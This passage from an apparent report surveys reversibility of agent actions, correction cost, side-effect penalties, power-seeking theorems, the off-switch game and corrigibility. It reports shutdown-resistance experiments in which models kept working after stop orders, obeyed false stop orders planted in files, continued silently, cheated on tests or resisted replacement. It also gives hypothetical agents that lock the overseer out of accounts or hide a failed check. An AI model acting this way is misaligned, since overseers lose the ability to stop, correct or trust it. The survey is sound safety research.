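The third condition is why an agent can't undo a disclosure. If it emails the guest list to the wrong hotel, deleting its own copy of the email doesn't remove the names from the hotel's inbox. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class any intended message to outsiders as irreversible. That class includes the workshop agent's harmless requests for quotes, so a tool's class is a poor guide to how much damage it can do.

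Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools, of which 203 affect the outside world. They classed 115 of those 203, or 57 per cent, as irreversible. Agents seem to use such tools rarely. Anthropic's classifier labelled only 0.8 per cent of actual tool calls irreversible, though its definition may have been looser.

Choosing the right label is hard. When Sufi reviewed 148 labels with help from an AI system, he chose the same class for 75 and a higher one for 67. The right class can also depend on details that aren't clear from a tool's name. For example, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three lost text in a rich editor.

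*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool call a reversibility score from 0 to 1 instead of a class. Before a call, the program looks for a sequence of actions that would undo it, and gives the call the score of the weakest step in that sequence. It blocks calls that score below 0.8. This improved average results in 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of task. Four of the six models got better at handling airline bookings, but the two that had been best without the program got worse. A customer may want something that can't be undone, and blocking the call then fails them.

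### When small losses add up

Checking each action separately can miss a large total. Suppose the workshop agent must ask the director before it risks more than €500 on a single action. It would ask about the deposit, but then buy six €350 tickets without asking, putting €2,100 at risk. POLAR's score has the same weakness, because a hundred steps that each score 0.9 still score 0.9 together.

Steps that are easy to reverse one at a time can be hard to reverse together. If an agent changes 500 records and restoring each one costs €2, restoring them all costs €1,000. If each restoration works 99 per cent of the time, about five records will stay wrong.

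*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes keeping a running total of possible losses. Before each action, software outside the agent's control estimates how much money would be lost for good if the action went wrong. It adds this estimate to the total and blocks the action if the result would exceed a limit. With a limit of €4,000, the workshop agent could pay the deposit and buy two tickets, for a total of €3,700, but the software would block the third ticket.

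The account can also cover many agents at once. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated fifty purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, for a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. A sudden price alert gave them all a reason to buy. Every order stayed within the $50,000 limit, but the company's losses averaged 2.4 times what it was willing to risk. With a thousand agents, the losses reached 48 times that amount.

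With the shared account, the software counted 52 per cent of each order's value against the limit, because 95 per cent of orders would lose less than that. A $50,000 order used up $26,000, so the limit allowed nine orders of that size. Losses stayed within the limit in all 300 runs. But only 14 per cent of the orders that followed the alert went through, and once the agents had used up the limit, even routine orders had to wait until it reset.

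The account is reliable only if its estimates are accurate. When the software charged half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32 per cent of runs. The alert could also make every order harder to recover from at once. When this cut the average recovery from 75 to 25 per cent, losses exceeded the limit in 59 per cent of runs, even though the balance showed no problem. Similarly, if a strike closes Lisbon's airport, the institute may lose the deposit and all six fares together.

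Some losses also have no obvious monetary value. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest that an account may need separate balances for money, exposed data and interrupted services. A balance for exposed data can limit how much more the agent reveals, but it can't recover a guest list the agent has already sent to the wrong hotel.

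## Whose options stay open

The same action can be easy for one party to undo and impossible for another. Waghmare and Sufi therefore judge reversibility for a particular principal, meaning the person or program whose authority and recovery tools count. If the workshop agent reserves hotel rooms through an account that only it can open, the agent can cancel them in a minute, but the director can't without its help.

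### The agent's options and the director's

An agent can keep its own options open while closing the overseer's. Suppose the workshop agent asks the finance office to put the whole budget on a card that the agent controls, and makes every booking through its own accounts. It can then change halls or cities at any time, but the director can't stop a payment or cancel a booking unless the agent cooperates. If she switches the agent off, she also loses access to the bookings.

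The director's options can also stay open after the agent's have closed. Suppose the contract for the hall lets the director, but not the agent, cancel within fourteen days for a full refund. Once the agent has paid the deposit, it can't change halls by itself, but the director still can during those fourteen days.

Keeping options open benefits whoever gets to decide later. An agent that delays commitments and holds resources in reserve may be very flexible and still be hard to correct.

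### What a correction would cost

One way to measure the overseer's options is to ask what it would cost her to change her mind now. Suppose she might revise the goal to g with probability P(g), and let C(g, t) be the least it would cost her to reach g from the situation after step t. Her average cost is

K(t) = sum over all likely revisions g of P(g) × C(g, t).

"Correction cost", the name used here for K, is this text's own term, and so is the notation. For the workshop, it might look like this:

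| Revision | Probability | Cost after step 5 | Cost after step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the order of the talks | 60% | €0 | €4 |
| Replace one speaker | 30% | €0 | €358 |
| Move to Vienna | 10% | €2 | €6,660 |
| **Correction cost, K** | | **€0.20** | **€776** |

Replacing a speaker after step 30 wastes a €350 ticket and takes four extra steps at €2 each. The move to Vienna is the least likely revision, but it accounts for 86 per cent of the average, so the director should look at the separate rows as well as the total. If a revision has become impossible, C(g, t) has to be her loss from doing without it, or the average would be infinite.

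The costs in the table apply when the agent carries out the change. If the director stops trusting the agent and has to work without it, she might need €400 of staff time to get into its accounts. Her correction cost is then €1,176, while the agent could still change course for €776.

Robot planners have used a similar average. In an example from *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot had to put block A in a red area, and moved block F to a blue area along the way. Its next task was to put block B in the blue area, so it had to move F again. A planner that included the expected effort of later tasks put F in a white area from the start. This took slightly more effort at first but saved a move later.

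### Penalties for closing options

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A robot that earns reward only for crossing a room may break a vase on the way, because nobody thought to penalise that. Researchers have tried to prevent such damage by penalising agents for closing off options in general.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalised an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. In a simple world, a state N steps away has a reachability of γ^N. If γ is 0.99, for example, the reachability is 0.99 for a state one step away and 0.74 for one thirty steps away. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with a baseline such as what would have happened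 if the agent had done nothing.

In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way and couldn't return exactly to its starting position whichever way it pushed. A penalty for irreversibility alone was the same for both directions, so the agent took the shorter route and pushed the box into a corner. Relative reachability penalised the corner more, because the agent can't move a box out of a corner, so the agent took the longer route.

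In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) rewarded the agent for still being able to complete a randomly chosen later task. This reward is the measure most similar to correction cost, because it averages over possible goals from the current situation. But it treats every goal as equally likely and measures distance in steps instead of money.

Under the first version of this reward, an agent in a simulated restaurant took a dish of sushi off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, since a later task might involve the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues corrected this by giving the agent credit only for tasks that would have remained possible if it had done nothing. With the corrected reward, the agent avoided both interference and damage in the four small worlds where the researchers could calculate the reward exactly. When a neural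 network estimated the reward, the agent caused between 0.12 and 1.04 side effects per run in the tests for damage, compared with 1 to 3 for an agent without the reward.

Both methods measure what the agent could reach if it acted as well as it could. They protect the overseer's options only while she can tell the agent what to do.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tried to protect the overseer's ability to intervene as well. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some extra goals, which can be random, and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

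penalty = sum over extra goals i of |Q_i(action) − Q_i(doing nothing)|.

Q_i is the most reward the agent could still collect on goal i. The agent scales the penalty, multiplies it by a number λ that sets how cautious the agent is, and subtracts the result from its ordinary reward.

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, which matters when someone is about to switch the agent off. If the agent does nothing, it will soon be unable to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch counts as a gain, and a penalty on losses alone would allow it. Turner and colleagues counted gains because "we also must remain able to implement the correction".

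In their tests, an agent with the full penalty that planned nine steps ahead left the switch alone. Agents penalised only for losses, including one using relative reachability, disabled it. So did an agent that compared only the next step, because that comparison captured too little of the effect. In a simple example with the same settings, the next-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, while the full effect is 250. The 2018 study also found that loss-only penalties could lead an agent to disable its switch, but warned that penalising gains may discourage useful changes.

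Even the full penalty measures what the agent can do. If the workshop agent changes the password on the hotel account, its own abilities stay about the same, so it incurs almost no penalty unless it predicts that the director would have used the account to stop it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a version that accepts other scores in place of Q and adjusts λ during use to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. A developer could in principle include a score for how hard it would be for the overseer to correct the agent's actions, though somebody would still have to estimate that difficulty.

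### Do most goals favour keeping options open?

These penalties matter partly because agents can have a reason to keep their own options open at the overseer's expense. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that most goals give agents such a reason in certain worlds.

Suppose, for example, that a player in the video game Pac-Man can either die at once or survive and eat a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and death gets the 10 in only two of them. In the other four, the player does best by staying alive.

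Turner and colleagues define power as the best result an agent could get, averaged across many goals. If each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1, an agent with one possible outcome expects 0.5, one that can choose between two expects 0.67, and one that can choose among ten expects 0.91. Being switched off leaves an agent with a single outcome, so under most goals it does better by avoiding shutdown. An agent that keeps its options open by avoiding shutdown takes away the overseer's option to stop it.

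The proof has several conditions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe all of it.
- The agent acts optimally for its goal.
- The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, so that relabelling the states turns the smaller set into part of the larger.
- "Most goals" means most ways of rearranging the same rewards among the states, with each arrangement counted equally.
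- For the result about shutdown, the agent cares only about its average reward over the long run.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the agent needn't be optimal. The process that produces its decisions only has to be retargetable, meaning that different settings (such as different rewards in training) would lead to different outcomes. If every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has n distinct counterparts that lead to the larger set, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

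Turner and Tadepalli's main example is the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player looks for treasure in a temple. An older learning method called DQN can't train a player to leave the first room, whatever the rewards, so the result doesn't apply to DQN. A method that explores better can train players to fetch treasure from other rooms, and most choices of reward then lead them to leave the first room. They speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

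The result depends on what the settings control. If four of five buttons kill the player, a method that picks buttons directly will choose a fatal one under most settings. The tendency to survive appears only when the method chooses among outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli also exclude agents whose goals match human interests and agents that aren't retargetable.

In the most detailed criticism, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that counting rearranged goals does little to predict how any actual agent will behave. For example, an agent that values being off at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will switch itself off, even though it would act differently if someone rearranged its values.

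Thorstad also imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it might count sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the theorem most goals favour going there. If agents would go, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because Dreamland's states are so alike, then the number of states is weak evidence of whether they would resist being switched off.

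Thorstad's third point is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking control of humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at others' expense, but say they don't yet understand when seeking power takes power away from others. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even agents with random desires would have certain biases, such as towards choices that leave less to chance. But according to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is useful for many goals, but accepts that in many situations this doesn't help predict what an agent will do.

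For an agent like the one organising the workshop, the theorem is a reason to check for this behaviour, but a poor basis for predicting it. Developers don't choose goals at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, and they train agents to follow instructions. The theorem does show that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any special desire to survive.

### The off-switch game

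An agent may have a reason to let the overseer stop it if she knows something it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this with a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to her, and has three choices:

- Act at once, which is worth U.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
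- Tell her what it plans to do and wait, so that she can either let it act or switch it off.

If the human knows whether U is positive and chooses accordingly, waiting is worth U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. Compared with the better of the other two choices, the robot gains

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This has the same form as the formula for the forest a government might clear, so it can't be negative, but here the new information comes from a person. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

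Suppose the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1. The third column gives its gain from waiting if the human never makes a mistake, and the last column gives its gain if she answers wrongly a tenth of the time.

| Standard deviation of U | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain, perfect overseer | Gain, overseer wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
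| 4 | 40% | 1.15 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | −0.10 |

As the robot becomes surer that the action is good, the amount it gains from deferring falls quickly. Reducing the standard deviation from 2 to 0.5 cuts the gain by a factor of more than ninety. The original game has no penalty for waiting. If waiting instead reduces the value of the outcome by 0.05, the robot stops asking even a perfect overseer once the standard deviation falls below about 0.85.

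A robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off when that person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution and that human mistakes follow a particular pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions unrealistic and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. The robot's best choice always depends on only five statistics.

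The human is also the robot's only source of information in the game. If the robot could learn what she wants in some other way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that an agent may also resist shutdown when it has information the human lacks, even if both want the same things. For example, the workshop agent may have read that the hall will raise its price tonight, and expect the director to stop the payment because she doesn't know this.

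A long task can weaken the incentive in another way. Switching the robot off is worth 0 in the game because it hasn't started yet. If the director stops the workshop agent after step 30, the institute has six useless tickets and a workshop that nobody is running. Suppose stopping now loses c, and U is the value of carrying on. The gain from waiting for the director's decision becomes

E[max(U, −c)] − max(E[U], −c).

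With a standard deviation of 2, the gain falls from 0.40 when c is 0 to 0.06 when c is 2. The agent is as unsure as before, but its earlier commitments have made a stop less useful, so it has less reason to offer one.

### An agent that is sure and wrong

It makes sense for a well-informed agent to ask less often, but an agent can be sure and wrong. Suppose it believes the standard deviation is 0.5, when its record of misjudging such actions implies 2. It expects to gain 0.004 by asking, so it won't accept a delay worth 0.05. Asking would actually gain 0.40, so the agent loses about 0.35 on average each time it goes ahead without asking. An agent certain that the director wants Lisbon sees no reason to show her the contract, although she would have stopped it.

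Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that designers should make the agent's uncertainty match the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty would make the agent defer more but also less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. This is sound advice, but following it requires designers to tell reliably when an agent is overconfident, which is much of the problem they are trying to solve.

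Another reply is that more obedience isn't always better. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that when people make mistakes, an agent can serve them better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following their literal orders. But this works only if the agent has understood those preferences, and a confidently mistaken agent will believe it has.

Other researchers try to make deference independent of the agent's confidence. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes preferences about shutdown independent of preferences about the task. Under such a design, learning more about which city the director prefers wouldn't change how the agent responds when she tells it to stop. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes an agent that already tries to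 serve the human's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It offers a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing the modified goal accepts updates.

It may also be possible to train agents to defer. *The Veto Variable* describes Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could plausibly make an agent's willingness to accept correction stable. Experiments that give agents a stop order partway through a task could test whether training has achieved this.

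*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving an agent several separate goals, along with a penalty, based on attainable utility preservation, that keeps the off switch working. It counts the switch as working if the agent actually turns off when it waits and the human replies "off". By itself, this test would miss the problem with the hotel account, because the director could switch the workshop agent off and still not have the password.

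## Whether agents accept correction in the middle of a task

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown without resisting or steering it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term and listed four requirements:

- The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive the people responsible for it.
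- It repairs safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
- It stays correctable as it changes, and any agents it creates are corrigible too.

A corrigible workshop agent would stop when the director told it to, and so would any helper program it had set up to email the speakers. It also wouldn't hide bad news to keep her from telling it to stop.

### When persistence becomes resistance

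An agent on a long task, such as organising a workshop, needs to persist when a hall doesn't answer or a payment page fails. Chin (2026) argues in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that persistence turns into resistance when an agent treats a person's intervention as one more obstacle. The agent should try to get past a declined card but not a stop order, even though both keep it from finishing.

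Training may blur this difference. When models learn maths and programming by trial and error, they are often rewarded mainly for the right final answer. Chin reports a suggestion from Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, that this training may also reward models for working around obstacles, including instructions.

An agent that keeps working after a stop order may be misreading the order rather than resisting it, just as agents often fail to take in a changed request.

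### Stopping before the work is done

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research began the best-known shutdown tests in 2025 and published them in 2026 as *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. In these tests, a model worked through a series of maths problems, then was told that asking for the next one would shut it down before it had finished.

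According to Chin, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 with one. The researchers later strengthened the instruction so that allowing shutdown took priority over all other instructions. Resistance fell but persisted in most models, and Grok 4 still resisted about 90 per cent of the time.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition.

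| What the model knew | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown until the message arrived | 7% |
| A shutdown message might come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance; the message came after it had finished the problems | 100% |

The first figure looks worse than Palisade's result for o3 partly because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions. Palisade's clarified wording worked less well when Google DeepMind tried it, so small differences in an instruction can have a large effect.

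### Turning recorded work into shutdown tests

Both experiments used one artificial task. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a wider range of work. They cut off the record of each task partway through and inserted an order to stop. A model then read the record as if the work were its own and chose what to do next.

The study used 50 tasks from each of three collections: software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench 2), and real developers' sessions with a coding agent (SWE-chat). Seven models each faced six versions of the order at ten points per task, for 63,000 planned tests. The agent could stop, postpone or refuse. It could also check a digital signature that proved the order came from its operator.

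| Tasks | Stopped | Resisted | No clear decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 96.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 90.3% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| SWE-chat | 96.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

An agent "resisted" if it postponed, refused or kept working. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of resistance, 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 did not exceed about 0.3 per cent in any collection.

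In a smaller set of runs, the agents had no way to check who had sent the order to stop. Biyani and colleagues report a large rise in resistance in these runs, including from 0 to 23 per cent for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench. But replies without a clear decision count as resistance in these runs and not in the main ones. The share of agents that clearly stopped, which is a fairer comparison, fell from 97 to 93 per cent on SWE-bench and from 90 to 83 per cent on Terminal-Bench. For Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, it fell from 94 to 77 per cent.

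Agents that can't check who sent an order may also obey the wrong people. Biyani and colleagues planted 32 false stop orders in files and query results that the agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely resisted real orders, obeyed 26 of the false ones. Qwen obeyed none, but it also ignored many real orders. If the workshop agent obeyed every stop message, a rival venue could halt the work by posting one on its website.

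### Whether resistance grows as the task proceeds

Biyani and colleagues recorded where in the task each order arrived. The table shows how often agents resisted at three points. The rows without a signature check again include replies with no clear decision.

| Tasks | First tenth | Just past halfway | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with signature check | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Terminal-Bench, with signature check | 4.0% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
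| SWE-bench, no check | 2.3% | 8.2% | 10.0% |
| Terminal-Bench, no check | 14.8% | 16.9% | 22.9% |

On SWE-chat, the rate stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent throughout, so there is no single trend. The averages also hide opposite patterns in individual models. On Terminal-Bench with the check, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 per cent in the first tenth to 2.9 per cent in the last, mostly because it stopped dismissing the orders as suspicious, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 1.0 to 8.7 per cent. The increases without a check were uneven, and each tenth had only about 30 replies per model.

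In these tests, position means the share of the recorded messages that the agent had read, not how much work was complete or how much a stop would waste. In the off-switch game, earlier commitments can weaken an agent's reason to let a person stop it. ShutdownMod doesn't test this, because it doesn't compare agents that had paid a deposit with agents at the same point in a task that hadn't.

### A drive to finish, unclear instructions or self-preservation

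ScienceAlert reports that the Palisade team considers a drive to complete the task a more likely explanation for resistance than a will to survive. The strongest evidence is that Gemini complied every time when the shutdown came after the maths problems. Some agents in ShutdownMod also gave this reason for resisting. In 12 to 26 per cent of cases of resistance, depending on the collection, they said that the task came first, and in another 5 to 14 per cent they said that they had nearly finished.

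If agents resist mainly to finish the task, they should resist less when the task no longer matters. One of the six orders was a notice that the requesting team had cancelled the task, and with the signature check, agents resisted it least in all three collections. But without the check, they resisted an emergency halt from a human overseer less than the cancellation notice, so the order's apparent authority seems to matter too.

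Google DeepMind attributes the resistance in its own test to ambiguity. The user had asked the model both to answer maths problems and to comply with a shutdown, and the model couldn't tell which request took priority. Some failures in ShutdownMod were also misunderstandings. When told that it had used 95 per cent of its token budget and must stop, Kimi K3 hurried to finish. On SWE-chat, 18.5 per cent of the resistance that the researchers could classify came from agents that agreed to stop but chose "postpone".

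Ambiguity can't explain every case. Grok 4 kept resisting under Palisade's strongest wording, and some agents in ShutdownMod carried on after confirming that a plain order to stop was genuine. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objects that a clear instruction may only outweigh a model's reasons for resisting. The model could still work out that staying on would help it finish, and act on that when no instruction applies. Ambiguity and a drive to finish are compatible explanations, since the drive has more influence on what a model does when the instruction is unclear.

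Self-preservation has the weakest support as an explanation for resistance. Chin reports that models in Palisade's tests resisted more when they learned that they would never run again. But Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs when Google DeepMind told it that it would be wiped and replaced. This doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival. ShutdownMod can't settle the question because none of its categories for the agents' stated reasons was a wish to keep running, and on SWE-bench half of the agents that resisted gave no reason.

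### Paying an agent to be indifferent

Suppose a developer rewards an agent for shutting down when someone presses a button. If the reward is too small, the agent has a reason to prevent the press, and if it is too large, the agent has a reason to cause one. Soares and colleagues examined a method called utility indifference, which adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same either way:

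adjustment = expected value if nobody presses the button − expected value of shutting down if someone does.

If the workshop agent expects a value of 10 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, the adjustment adds 8 to the value of shutting down. A press is then also worth 10, so the agent won't give up any value to make one more or less likely.

The agent also won't put any effort into keeping the button working. Suppose it writes a program that sends the invitations, and adding a stop function would take one extra minute. Without that function, shutting down would go badly, but the adjustment would rise to make up for it, so the agent skips the function to save the minute.

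The method can lead an agent to have itself stopped. In one of Soares and colleagues' examples, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. Suppose it arranges for someone to press the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The method adjusts the value of a press to match, so the agent expects 10 instead of 5 if it makes this arrangement.

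Soares and colleagues also ask what shutting down should mean for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Stopping the machines at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building first would keep the agent running for days. The workshop agent has the same problem after step 30, so the director has to say whether "stop" includes telling the six speakers.

### Learning without learning from interruptions

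An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and brings it in, so it gets no reward. Carrying therefore averages 0.5, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to carry boxes.

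Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, not as part of its task. During an interruption, a separate policy chooses the robot's actions. The robot is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it still learns to act as though nobody would interrupt it again.

Whether it does so depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of an action from its reward plus the value of what comes next:

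- Q-learning adds the value of the **best** next action.
- Sarsa adds the value of the next action the robot **actually takes**.

Suppose going outside gives no reward itself, and each trip ends after one box. Q-learning assigns going outside a value of 1, because it uses the value of the best next action, carrying a box, even on days when the robot is shut down instead. Sarsa averages the dry days and the wet ones and gets 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

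*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which deleting interrupted runs from the training data makes an agent more likely to end up where people interrupt it.

The proof for Q-learning has two conditions that matter for long tasks. First, the robot has to keep trying every action in every situation, so the button can't work every time during training, though its chance of working approaches 100 per cent as training goes on. Second, the robot must be able to get from any situation to any other, which rules out irreversible actions. The robot meets this condition because it can always go back into the warehouse, but the workshop agent doesn't, because it can't take back an announcement.

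### Changing the goal so that the agent accepts updates

The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* starts with a goal that the agent already has and builds a version that accepts changes. First, it gives the agent a free way to refuse any update, including a shutdown, so the agent has no reason to pay for another way to prevent one. Then it rewards each action by what the action would have achieved under the original goal if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus, δ, for accepting:

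new reward = value of the action if the agent refuses updates + δ if it accepts them.

The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it gains nothing later by protecting its goal now. In a simple example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target. It must pass a tile that may trigger a shutdown, but it can make a detour to a button that blocks the signal. With invented values and a bonus of 0.1, its options look like this:

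| Option | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | **10** | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 5 | **10.1** |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the transformed goal, the agent goes straight to the target and accepts a shutdown if one comes. It gets the bonus whether or not anyone sends a shutdown signal, so it has no reason to provoke one. An extension penalises creating other agents that aren't corrigible, but it assumes the developer already knows which actions would create them.

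Agents trained on such a grid usually behaved as intended with the transformation and almost never without it. In a second grid, an agent picked fruit and sometimes received an update that changed which fruit it should pick. Agents trained with the transformation again came closest to the intended behaviour. Agents given large rewards for accepting updates did nearly as well, but they passed up ripe fruit beside them to reach fruit that would trigger an update.

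The study also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models knew that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat.

| Average of three models | Goal: pass the tests | Same goal, with an option to prevent shutdown | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Tried to avoid detection | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |
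| Prevented shutdown | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |

The models cheated as often as before but almost stopped resisting. An agent can therefore accept correction and still have a goal that needs correcting. The researchers described the new goal only in the prompt, so the result resembles Google DeepMind's finding about clear instructions and doesn't yet show that training a language model on such a goal would work.

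Other training has reduced one kind of resistance. Chin reports that Anthropic trained Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI, which cut the rate of harmful attempts to avoid being replaced from 65 to 19 per cent in one test. Newer Claude models are at or close to zero. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure in advanced models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, so progress on one test may not carry over to these other failures.

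### Comparing only tasks of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who also worked on ShutdownMod, proposes an agent that doesn't care how soon someone stops it. The agent has preferences only between courses of events of the same length. It may prefer a good forty-step workshop to a bad one, but it has no preference between running for ten steps and running for forty.

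Suppose the director may stop the workshop agent after step 10, and the agent could put some effort into making this less likely.

| Option | Chance of a stop | Result if stopped at step 10 | Result if it runs to step 40 | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 50% | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Try to prevent the stop | 10% | 2 | 9 | 8.3 |

An ordinary agent compares average results across runs of different lengths and tries to avoid being stopped. Thornley's agent compares its options separately for each run length. Working normally gives better results than resisting in both the shorter and the longer run, so the agent doesn't put effort into resisting.

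*Corrigibility Transformation* objects that this can make an agent perform worse, and that the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. For example, if one shutdown command in a thousand fails, the agent would plan for continuing to run after the command as carefully as if every command failed.

### Accepting a stop is different from preparing for one

An agent that accepts every correction may still make corrections hard to carry out. Safely interruptible learning and the corrigibility transformation both lead an agent to plan as though nobody will stop it. This removes its reason to resist correction, but also its reason to keep its commitments easy to undo.

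Suppose a hall offers the workshop agent €200 off if it gives up the right to a refund of the €3,000 deposit. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the director will move the workshop, the expected loss is €300, which is more than the discount, so the agent should decline. An agent would accept if it planned as though the director will never change her mind. When she later writes to move the workshop to Vienna, it obeys at once, and the institute loses the deposit. *Corrigibility Transformation* suggests using the original goal to account for harm from shutdowns. The workshop agent's developer could likewise add a penalty to its goal for commitments that would be expensive to reverse.

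### What the overseer can know

A director who orders an agent to stop may not notice that it has carried on. Of the agents that resisted, only 17 per cent on SWE-bench and 29 per cent on Terminal-Bench said so by choosing "postpone" or "refuse". Most of the others issued the next command. Software that checks only for refusals would miss them, so the director should also check that payments and emails have stopped. An agent's statement that it has stopped isn't proof either. Biyani and colleagues recorded only the agents' replies, not whether a running program ended.

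Test results may also make agents look more obedient than they are, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to rate how likely each record was to come from a test, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 that the same two models gave to records of real use. These ratings don't show whether the tested agents themselves recognised a test.

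The director also needs to know when there is something to correct. Suppose the workshop agent can't open a hall's safety certificate, books the hall anyway and reports only that the booking is complete. The director would have stopped the payment if she had known, but she has no reason to ask. A shutdown test wouldn't catch this, because it begins when the agent is told to stop. The director could tell the agent that, before it asks her to approve a payment, it must list every check it couldn't complete.

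## Setting the pace of commitment

The director can stop a bad payment only if she hears about it before the agent makes it. How fast the agent should commit therefore depends on how often she looks at its work and how hard each step would be to undo.

### A rule for each decision

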